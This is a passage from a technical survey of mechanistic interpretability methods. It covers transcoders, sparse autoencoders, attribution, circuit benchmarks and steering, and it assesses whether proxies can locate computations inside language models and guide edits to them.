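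An explanation devised after seeing one result may also fail to fit the next. When Claude Haiku 3.5 calculated 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this might suggest that the model added 9 to itself. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such patterns.

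### From Dallas to Sacramento

The experiment that changed Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" also works on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*).

They began with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and built an attribution graph using a CLT with 2.5 million features. Reading the features by hand, they found a group for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". This suggests that Gemma first works out which state Dallas is in and then finds that state's capital. The graph for a similar prompt about Oakland had a group of features for California.

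They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4, and set the California features to ten times their original strength. Before the change, Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1% on a reworded version of the prompt, and "Sacramento" was not among its five most likely tokens. After the change, "Sacramento" had a probability of 30.3% and "Austin" had 8.7%.

This is much better evidence than the graph alone, because the original model's answer changed as the graph predicted. If the change had only damaged the model, "Austin" might have become less likely, but the capital of the replacement state would probably not have become the top answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the features belong to the transcoder but the answer comes from the original model, so a proxy that misrepresents the computation will tend to predict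 effects that don't appear. The paper concludes that this kind of test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The swap still doesn't establish that Gemma looks up the capital of whatever state it represents internally. The California features might simply make "Sacramento" more likely wherever they appear. Researchers could test this by adding the same features to a prompt asking for the state's largest city. Gemma should answer "Los Angeles" if it uses the features to represent California, but "Sacramento" if they just promote that answer. Hanna and colleagues don't report this comparison.

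The intervention also limits what the experiment can test. Hanna and colleagues applied the change over layers 16 to 21 and held the MLP outputs in that range fixed. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0, so only the MLPs in the last four could change in response. The experiment shows what those layers do with information about California, but not how the earlier layers get from Dallas to Texas.

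Multiplying the features by −4 and 10 may produce states that no prompt would, so the result may not show whether Gemma normally uses these directions. The same question arose with the three-neuron network. One test is to increase the strength gradually and see whether "Sacramento" becomes more likely while the features are still in their usual range. Another is to copy Gemma's own activations from the Oakland prompt, as in an ordinary interchange intervention. If this also produces "Sacramento", information that determines the answer passes through the place where the activations were copied. This second test needs no dictionary, but it can't show whether the transcoder has described the information correctly.

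Gemma could also use a second path, straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside the one through Texas. A large enough change to the state features could override this path without revealing it. Setting the Texas features to zero would better test how much Gemma depends on them, but the result would be hard to interpret if the CLT captured only some of Gemma's information about Texas.

### Controls

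*What Happens Inside Agent Memory* shows how controls can change the conclusion. The paper studies language models that store facts between conversations, and it traces the transcoder features behind three operations: writing a fact, managing the store (deciding whether to add, update or delete an entry) and reading from it. The researchers used most of the prompts to find the ten features that recurred most often for each operation, and kept 30% for testing. On the test prompts, they set the ten features to zero and measured how much the probability of the model's top prediction changed. As a control, they repeated the test with random active features from the same layers and token position.

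In Qwen 3 0.6B, the selected features for managing the store changed the probability by 0.259 more than random features. The difference was 0.004 for writing and 0.012 for reading, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Yet the replacement model agreed with Qwen 3 0.6B on 98.7% of top tokens. A researcher who relied on that agreement could have drawn a convincing graph for writing or reading using features that had no measurably larger effect than random ones.

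A small effect can also mean that the behavior depends on more features than the researchers changed. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the difference for writing rose from 0.224 when they changed ten features to 0.358 when they changed a hundred. A large difference shows only that the selected features matter more than typical ones, not that their labels are right. Researchers choose these features for their strong connections to the output, so they would expect them to have a larger effect than random features even if the labels were wrong.

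For a trained alignment map, as for an SAE, the most useful control is an untrained copy of the network. But the difference between the scores on the trained and untrained networks isn't a reliable measure of learning. Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear maps did worse on the fully trained versions of the two smallest Pythia models than on the untrained ones. They suggest that long training had pushed these models' states closer together, which made the information harder for the map to extract.

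Held-out inputs help only if they differ from the training inputs in a way that matters. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps did well on new sentences with names from their training data, but their accuracy was low on sentences with new names. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find their order. A comparable test for the adding network would train the map on small numbers and test it on larger ones.

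Restricting the map to a rotation limits its ability to compute the answer itself, as long as researchers choose the restriction before they see the results. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is already reason to think that the network represents the variable linearly. Otherwise, they suggest comparing maps of different complexity to see how much each increase in complexity improves accuracy. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, maps with one or two nonlinear layers reached 100% accuracy only later in training, while an eight-layer map did so almost from the start. The simpler maps therefore show a change during training that the eight-layer map does not.

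Finally, researchers should test rival hypotheses with the same search, using the same kind of map and the same number of dimensions. A rival's failure is informative only if the map could have found the rival. In the task with four vectors, one rival was that the network copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step. All the maps scored about 50% on it, roughly what guessing would give. Further experiments suggested that the network's state did contain the first vector and that the nonlinear map was too small to use it, so the low scores are weaker evidence against the rival than they appear.

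## Can a proxy show where in the model a computation happens?

Locating a computation requires less of a proxy than explaining it. Researchers can establish that a layer adds two numbers without knowing how it adds them. The location may be a layer, a token position, a neuron, a direction in the activations or a set of weights, and some of these narrow the search much more than others. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, so identifying the layer still leaves thousands of candidate neurons.

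Researchers have to map a proxy's feature back to the original model before it can show where a computation happens. They can look for a neuron that detects and writes the same directions, or treat the feature's direction at a given layer as the location. With a per-layer transcoder, the layer is known. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), even the layer is uncertain, because a CLT can place a computation in an earlier layer than the one where the model does it.

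Finding information at a layer doesn't show that the layer computed it. If layer 3 writes to the residual stream that a noun is plural, the stream carries this forward, and a probe may find it at layer 20. Ablating it at layer 20 could also make the model choose the wrong verb form, even though layer 3 computed it. To locate the computation, researchers have to compare the state just before a component with the state just after it.

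### Ranking, ablating and comparing

The search usually starts with *attribution*, which scores every unit by its estimated effect on the output. Ablating units one at a time would give exact effects, but Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Researchers therefore estimate each effect by multiplying the change in the unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

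Multiplying a neuron's activation by the output's gradient can give an inaccurate estimate of the effect of setting the neuron to zero. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(n-1)$ and the neuron $n$ is at 3. The gradient there is 1, so the estimated effect is 3, but the output only falls from 2 to 0. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over the path from 0 to 3. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 after that, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is $3 \times 2/3 = 2$, which is correct.

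No method that scores units one at a time deals well with backup units, which can produce the same output when others are removed. If the output is $\min(1, n_1+n_2)$ and both neurons are at 1, removing either changes nothing, but removing both takes the output to 0. So after mapping the top-scoring features back to the model, researchers should ablate them as a group. They should also ablate everything else to see whether the behavior remains. Breaking the behavior is weak evidence on its own that the ablated features compute it, because damage in many places can break it.

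Researchers then need a control to compare the damage with. Units from the same layer and token position that are about as active as the tested group make a fairer control than random units. Most units do almost nothing on a given input, so nearly any active group will cause more damage than random units.

### A benchmark for location claims

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test for these methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One track is about finding *circuits*, the components and connections that a model needs for a task. The tasks include completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. To score a circuit $C$, they replace everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer:

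$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over the contrasting one, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything replaced. If $m$ is 5 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 4 for the circuit, then $f = 3/4$.

Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and report two scores. The area under the curve is larger when circuits do the task well, and the area between the curve and 1 is smaller when they behave like the model. A circuit with $f = 1.2$ omits something that lowers the model's performance on the task, which improves the first score and worsens the second. The second score is therefore better for finding everything involved in a behavior.

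On that score, where 0 is perfect, random circuits got between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method overall, which scores connections with integrated gradients, got between 0.00 and 0.22. Measuring each connection's exact effect was not reliably better, getting 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on a small Qwen model. On a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to use a known circuit, this method ranked the true connections below the others more often than not. They suggest that the method had too few examples, and that the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

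In the other track, researchers try to locate one variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. They submit a set of units, and the benchmark tests those units with interchange interventions. Mueller and colleagues compared directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), SAE features and the raw coordinates of the model's hidden vectors. They call these coordinates "neurons", although most are not MLP neurons. They trained a mask to select the useful SAE features and coordinates. The table gives the percentage of interventions that succeeded at the best layer.

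| Variable and model | DAS | Raw coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer token, Gemma-2-2B | 97 | 99 | 90 | 100 |
| Position of the right answer, Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 84 | 65 | 77 |
| A city's continent, Gemma-2-2B | 85 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| Carried one in addition, Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

SAE features were generally no better than raw coordinates and often worse. This is a poor result for a dictionary meant to provide better units, though it covers only two public families of SAEs. Swapping the whole vector was enough to locate the answer token, so researchers can find a layer and token position without any dictionary. Finer units matter when a vector contains several variables and the researcher wants to change only one.

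DAS did best, but it is the only method here that searches for directions to match the variable being tested, and such a search can succeed even in a network that lacks the variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on this track from methods that use nonlinear maps, but such maps also succeeded on Sutter and colleagues' untrained networks. A higher score may therefore not mean that a method has located the variable more accurately. The benchmark would benefit from including an untrained copy of each model as a control.

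*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RelP, an attribution method that needs only one backward pass, does better than the other attribution methods.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does this even though language models represent the months in a circle, so it could find the answer by moving halfway round.

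They located the addition by training DAS directions at each stage of the network, always at the last token. Just before the layer-18 MLP, swapping the directions for the starting month worked almost every time. Just after it, the success rate dropped by about 80 points, and swapping the directions for the answer now worked. The model therefore probably combines the two inputs in this MLP. A probe for the circle of months would have suggested a different location, because it finds the circle at the month's own token in every layer but doesn't find it reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

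To get from the layer to its neurons, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output direction $d$ lies within the space that DAS had found for the answer:

$$\omega(d) = \frac{\|R^{\top}d\|}{\|d\|}$$

The columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this space. For ordinary addition, the space has 16 dimensions out of 4,096, so a random direction would score about $\sqrt{16/4096} \approx 0.06$. Only 28 neurons scored above 0.4.

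Setting these 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero, more than 14,000 of them, left accuracy at 86%. The main text has no comparison with random sets of 28, but given the second result, it seems unlikely that 28 of the others would matter nearly as much. The list is probably incomplete, because most of the lost accuracy came from sums of two large numbers.

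The location of these neurons is probably not an artifact of training the module that selected them. DAS directions trained separately on months and weekdays led to 16 and 15 neurons, all of them among the 28, which would be unlikely if the selection were an artifact. The ablation also doesn't depend on DAS. If DAS had selected the wrong neurons, zeroing them would probably have had little effect.

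The neurons may also explain why the benchmark's search for a carried one had poor results. They fall into groups whose activity repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, one group indicates that the sum is even, and another that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A model that adds this way may have no separate variable for carrying.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then checked whether transcoders for the same layer contain the same mechanism. Using the same space and cutoff of 0.4, they selected 87 features from a public transcoder with 131,072 features. Of these, 63 write in nearly the same direction as one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 match less closely. To ablate a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the output of the original MLP.

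| Removed from layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

Removing all the features does almost as much damage as removing the neurons, so this transcoder does show where the computation happens. But Shabalin and Piotrowski used the DAS space to pick the features, so the result doesn't show that someone with only the transcoder would have found them.

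They conclude that the 24 weaker matches are artifacts of training. The numbers don't quite support this, because if those features did nothing, removing them along with the other 63 should leave accuracy near 75%, but it falls to 31%. One possible explanation is that the model answers correctly as long as the right answer stays ahead of the alternatives. If the right answer leads by 10 points, and one group of features contributes 8 points and the other 4, removing either group leaves it ahead, but removing both does not. A group can therefore matter even if removing it alone doesn't change the model's answer.

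The 24 features are also a poor control for the 63, because only 10 of the 24 fire on addition prompts. Shabalin and Piotrowski report no ablation of random features with similar activity, so part of the drop to 30.6% could come from disturbing the layer's output. The disturbance is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because the neuron ablation gave a closely matching result.

### Counting characters in a line

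To predict the next line break in text with a fixed line width, a model has to track the length of the current line. Earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku found features that fire at particular distances from the start of a line. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B, using passages of *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped at widths from 30 to 80 characters. They plotted the average activity of every feature and neuron against position in the line.

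Of the eight features with the cleanest peaks at layer 20, seven each tracked a single neuron that peaked at the same position. Most of these seven also matched their neuron in the directions they detect and write, so anyone who found one of these features could have named a neuron instead.

These eight features are a favorable selection, though. Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for having a peak, and only 27 of them matched a neuron's weights. Similar activity is also a weak criterion by itself. The eighth feature had a broad peak, and 462 neurons followed its curve with a correlation above 0.7, but none of them detected a similar direction.

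These matches show where Gemma represents line position, but show less clearly where it uses that information. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose layer 20 partly because the positions form a clear spiral in the activations around that layer. But they note that the corresponding space has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, and ablating the neurons in later layers only slightly reduced the accuracy of line-break predictions. The evidence for where the computation happens is therefore much weaker than in the addition case, even though the features and neurons match well.

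### Circuits made of neurons

If good features often turn out to be neurons, it makes sense to search the neurons directly. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". The researchers ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set the rest to their average activations on 40 new pairs.

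About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost completely, and ablating them removed most of it. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller for the same performance. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the MLP has mixed the neurons together. Circuits in those coordinates had to be about 100 times larger.

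RelP accounted for the rest of the improvement. It makes a linear version of the model for one input by freezing the attention patterns, the normalization and part of each neuron's activation function, and then takes the gradient. Where the model multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the gradient. For $3 \times 4 = 12$, each factor would otherwise get credit for the full 12, for a total of 24. Halving gives each factor credit for 6.

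None of this requires training a new module. The linear version is still a proxy for the model, and its approximations can cause the wrong neurons to rank highest. But it can't add a neuron the model doesn't have, and Arora and colleagues run the final tests on the original model.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Steering changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except the one for the concept of a state. On most of 50 similar questions, weakening a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

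Language models generate the labels for these neurons, and a fine-tuned model chooses the best of 20 candidate descriptions. This approach therefore uses a learned proxy to describe the units rather than to find them. One neuron in the group for saying "Austin" has a description about words ending in "un". The circuits are also hard to read. In the agreement task, it took roughly 100,000 connections between neurons to preserve over 80% of the model's preference.

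### Splitting up the weights

A computation may be spread over many neurons or several layers, and then no list of single neurons describes it well. *Parameter decomposition* looks for sets of weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into *components*, vectors of the same length that ideally each carry out one mechanism. A component can include weights from any number of neurons and layers.

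Training requires the components to add up to the original weights, and for each input it tries to identify the few that the network needs. Transcoders have no such constraint. But many different sets of components have the same sum. For example, a network that copies two inputs to two outputs can be split in at least two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

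On the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first split needs only one component for each input, while the second needs both. On (1, 1) and (1, −1), the reverse is true. The network is the same in both cases, so which split looks simpler depends on the training data.

This suggests that parameter decomposition can introduce structure too. If (1, 1) came up often enough in the data, training might give it its own component, like the datapoint feature in Olah's transcoder. Because the components must sum to the original weights, the other components have to cancel any extra weights in that one. The full set therefore still describes the original network exactly, but an individual component isn't guaranteed to describe part of it accurately.

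The original method also relied on attribution to decide which components an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced its successor, lists this as one of several problems, because attributions often approximate causal effects badly. The newest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), uses ablations instead. That paper reasonably describes components with the right properties as good candidates for a network's mechanisms. A candidate still needs the same tests as a feature or a group of neurons, including a comparison with other components of similar size.

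### What a wrong label changes

Suppose that Feucht and colleagues had studied only the questions about months and called their 16 neurons "month neurons". The label would be wrong, since the same neurons add ordinary numbers. But the neurons would still be in layer 18, and the effect of ablating them on those questions would be the same. A location claim survives a wrong label if researchers have mapped the feature to something in the original model and shown by intervention, with a suitable control, that the behavior depends on it. (Whether it is also a good place to edit the model is a separate question.)

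*What Happens Inside Agent Memory* reports that, in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the same cluster of features around layer 34 appeared both when the model wrote facts to its memory and when it read them back. Copying the activations of ten of these features between unrelated prompts changed 110 of 200 predictions, whereas copying other features from the same layers changed none. The cluster clearly matters, but it would be wrong to label it as storing the answer, because the model never switched to the other prompt's answer.

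Other claims depend on the label from the start. Someone who wants to know where a model represents honesty might search a dictionary for features labeled "honesty" and ablate them. If the label is wrong, they have located something else, and a large effect shows only that it matters. Claiming that the neurons do nothing else requires separate tests, as the month neurons show.

Claims that something is absent are the least secure, because they require the dictionary to be complete as well as correctly labeled. For example, the CLT's account of the software license could have led someone to conclude that grammar plays no part in Gemma's prediction, but the steering experiment suggested that it does.

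## Does an edit found with a proxy work in the original model?

Ablating the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found would probably stop Llama-3.1-8B from doing arithmetic with months, but the model would also lose most of its ability to add ordinary numbers. A correct account of where a computation happens can therefore lead to a bad edit. An edit can also do exactly what its author wanted even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

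### Three ways to make an edit

In an *activation edit*, researchers add or subtract a feature's direction in the original model's activations while it runs. The rabbit-to-mouse and Texas-to-California experiments worked this way. For the edit to work, the direction has to affect the later layers as intended. If the edit depends on how active the feature is, the proxy also has to detect the feature at the right moments. The edit can work even if the proxy is wrong about how the model produced the activation.

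In a *replacement edit*, researchers install the proxy in place of part of the model and then change the proxy. Because the proxy's features are parts of this replacement model, researchers can know what they changed even if the proxy isn't faithful to the original. But users get the replacement model's abilities, and the same change may do something different in the original.

In a *weight edit*, researchers change the original model's own weights and then discard the proxy. If they use the proxy to choose which weights to change, it has to locate the computation correctly. A cross-layer transcoder that placed a computation in an earlier layer than the original model does would lead them to edit the wrong weights. If they only use the proxy to decide what to fine-tune the model on, it doesn't need to be nearly as faithful.

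A small example shows how the three edits differ. Suppose an MLP outputs (3, 1), and its transcoder reconstructs this as (2.7, 1.1). One feature has an activation of 2 and writes along (1, 0), so it contributes (2, 0) to the reconstruction. Removing it leaves (0.7, 1.1). If the later layers receive this vector, the reconstruction error affects them along with the edit. For example, the second entry has risen from 1 to 1.1, although the feature doesn't write to it.

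To avoid this, researchers usually compute the error before the edit, here (0.3, −0.1), and add it back afterwards, which gives (1, 1). Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, edit SAE features this way. If $z$ and $z'$ are the feature activations before and after the edit, and only feature $f$ changes, then

$$h' = \hat{h}(z') + \big(h - \hat{h}(z)\big) = h + (z'_f - z_f)\,d_f$$

Everything cancels except the change in the edited feature, so mistakes in the rest of the dictionary don't affect the result. If researchers add a fixed amount of the direction $d_f$, they don't need the encoder.

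Keeping the error can leave part of the concept in place, because the error may contain some of it. If the concept accounts for 2.3 of the 3 units in the first entry, removing the feature leaves 0.3 units of the concept behind. Setting the activation to −0.3 would remove the rest, but researchers don't know that number. This may be why Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative values.

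The simplest weight edit for this feature removes the direction (1, 0) from the MLP's output. The output becomes (0, 1), because the edit also removes the 1 unit in that direction that did not come from the feature. The edit removes this direction on every other input too, including those where the feature is inactive.

### Editing where the fact is not stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. The paper did not use a learned proxy, but people who use a proxy to choose where to edit a model rely on the same assumption.

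They used *causal tracing* to locate each fact. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Autonomous University of Madrid", so that the model no longer answered "Spain". Then they restored the original activations at a few layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Separately, they inserted a false answer at various layers using ROME, an editing method that changes one matrix in one MLP.

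The edits generally did not work better where tracing had found the fact, as they should have if location mattered. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

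ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

An edit may be able to override what other layers store. For example, if layers 10 to 13 each add 1 to the model's score for "Spain", an edit at layer 5 that adds 10 to the score for "Sweden" changes the answer to "Sweden", even though layer 5 never stored the fact.

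This also weakens the opposite inference, that a successful edit shows where a behavior is located in the model. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter model answering questions that invite common misconceptions. They used probes to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering vector at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, but adding one at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads are special.

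They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, and the random heads often did as well as the selected ones. Both did about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and none of those five had high probing accuracy. The earlier difference came from how they had built the steering vectors, which used the same activation statistics as the probes. A comparison with random locations is therefore only fair if the edits there are equally well optimized.

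The trained edits may have added new behavior instead of changing an existing mechanism, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the selected heads play a role in truthfulness. Those heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

An edit can also fail when the explanation is right. For example, a backup component may take over, the dictionary may capture only part of the concept, or the change may be so large that the output becomes nonsense.

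### What counts as success

Hase and colleagues scored their edits on three kinds of prompt. Suppose an edit is meant to make a model say that Paris is in Italy, and the model gives "Italy" a probability of 0.02 before the edit. The *rewrite score* is the increase in this probability divided by the largest possible increase. If the probability rises to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. The *paraphrase score* is the same measure for reworded prompts. If "Italy" reaches only 0.40 on those prompts, the score is about 0.39, so the edit's effect depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

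The *neighborhood score* measures how well the edit leaves similar facts unchanged. If the probability that Marseille is in Italy also rises from 0.02 to 0.30, the score is $1 - 0.28/0.98$, or about 0.71, where 1 means no change. An edit that made "Italy" more likely everywhere could do well on the first two scores but badly on this one.

An edit can damage more than similar facts, so researchers should also test unrelated abilities, such as following instructions or solving math problems. Finally, they need to compare the edit with simpler methods. If adding a sentence to the prompt works better and does less damage, researchers have little practical reason to use the proxy, though the edit may still help them understand the model.

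### Choosing a feature to edit

Researchers often choose features by how closely their activations track a behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that researchers generally can't determine an edit's effect from this evidence, because the edit may move the activations in a direction that ordinary prompts never move them.

For example, suppose a network's state is $(x, 0)$ on every ordinary input, and its output is $x$. The network might compute $h_1 + 5h_2$ or $h_1 - 5h_2$, and no amount of ordinary data could distinguish the two. If a feature detects $x$ and writes along (0.6, 0.8), adding one unit of it raises the output by 4.6 in the first case and lowers it by 3.4 in the second. Researchers have the network, so they can compute the gradient of its output and immediately tell which case holds.

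Guo and colleagues tested this with SAEs for models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They removed features one at a time and looked at the cases where the output changed. The gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of these cases, while a linear probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than chance, probably because it read only the last token. If a feature is active only on earlier tokens, such a probe predicts no change, which counts as a miss.

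In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard importance test ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. The example was chosen after the overall results were known, so it only illustrates the problem. The gradient can also mispredict the effect of large changes.

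### Steering against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of steering methods. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, and tests whether each method can make the models include a given concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0.

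| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest steering methods. Researchers subtract the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, then add the result to the model's activations. This method outperformed the SAE features using only 144 labeled examples per concept.

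The last two rows support Guo and colleagues' argument. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where guessing scores 0.5, but made steering slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels are partly to blame. A language model had written the labels, and they often described particular words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore labeled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags, kept up to 50 of the best pairs for each site, and steered Gemma-2-9B with them. For several sites, the scores were close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though still below the score for prompting.

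This is good evidence that AxBench underrated SAE features, but the comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA was scored on the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. The method also starts with features that match a tag well, whereas someone who needs to steer a particular concept may find that no feature matches it.

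Their pipeline included a filter for features that affect the output, and removing the filter made little difference. This seems to conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues, but the tasks are different. Steering a model strongly toward baseball only has to produce text about baseball, which is probably much easier than predicting how one removal will change the probability of a particular answer.

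Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and doubt that it is useful in production. In AxBench, stronger steering consistently made models worse at following instructions, whatever the method.

### Removing a cue or a body of knowledge

Editing SAE features has worked better for removing a misleading cue. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. The researchers looked through the SAE features that most affected its decisions and removed those that seemed to be about gender. The classifier then recognized professions more accurately in data where gender was no longer a clue. A similar approach with neurons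 was less successful.

The experiment assumed that no balanced data was available for retraining the classifier, which would have been the simpler method. The SAE was useful because people could recognize irrelevant features without examples that separated them from the relevant ones. The edit didn't require a complete account of how the model represents gender, and the test on balanced data would have revealed badly wrong feature labels.

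Removing knowledge is harder. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models fail questions about biology relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Editing a single biology feature could make the models fail some of the questions, with little effect on subjects outside biology. Setting the feature activations to zero was ineffective, so they had to make them negative. Editing several features at once removed knowledge of more topics, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing fine-tuning method.

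These edits also don't erase the knowledge. They change the model's activations, not its weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit. Even with the edit in place, a wrong answer to one question doesn't show that the model would fail if the question were reworded.

### Running the model with the proxy installed

A replacement edit requires installing the proxy in the model, which can make the model's predictions worse before any edit is made. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced one MLP in Pythia-160M with a transcoder, and the model's predictions became about as bad as those of a version of Pythia trained on only a quarter of the data.

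They then tried to replace the transcoder's encoder with natural-language explanations. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of the 32,768 features. Another language model used each explanation to predict how active the feature should be on the last token of a text. The transcoder's decoder turned these predictions into the layer's output. If the explanations were good enough, people could in principle edit the model by rewriting them.

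With all the features replaced, the model did about as well as a version trained on 10% to 15% of the data. Removing the layer's output gave a similar result, so the explanations preserved almost nothing of what the layer contributes.

The main problem was false alarms. Only 32 features should be active on any token, but the predictor was right about only 80% of the inactive ones, which means about 6,500 false alarms per token. Even 99% accuracy on inactive features would leave about 327. When the predictions were adjusted so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, many of these mistakes disappeared, but so did many correct predictions. The explanations were single sentences and the predictor was a fairly small model, Llama 3 8B, so more precise explanations might do better. Still, a label can describe a feature's strongest examples well and be far too vague to replace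 the feature.

Proxies lose much less if they only have to model a change. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied a math model and a version of it that had been through further training to reason at length. They kept the math model's MLPs and trained a small transcoder beside each one to supply what the further training had added:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{reasoning}}(x)$$

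The attention layers came from the reasoning model. The adapters $T$ reduced the combined model's disagreement with the reasoning model from 28.5% of top tokens to between 9% and 14%, depending on how many features could be active. They typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added on math and science tests. Most of the remaining gap may be due to the training data, because directly fine-tuning the MLPs on the same data left a similar gap.

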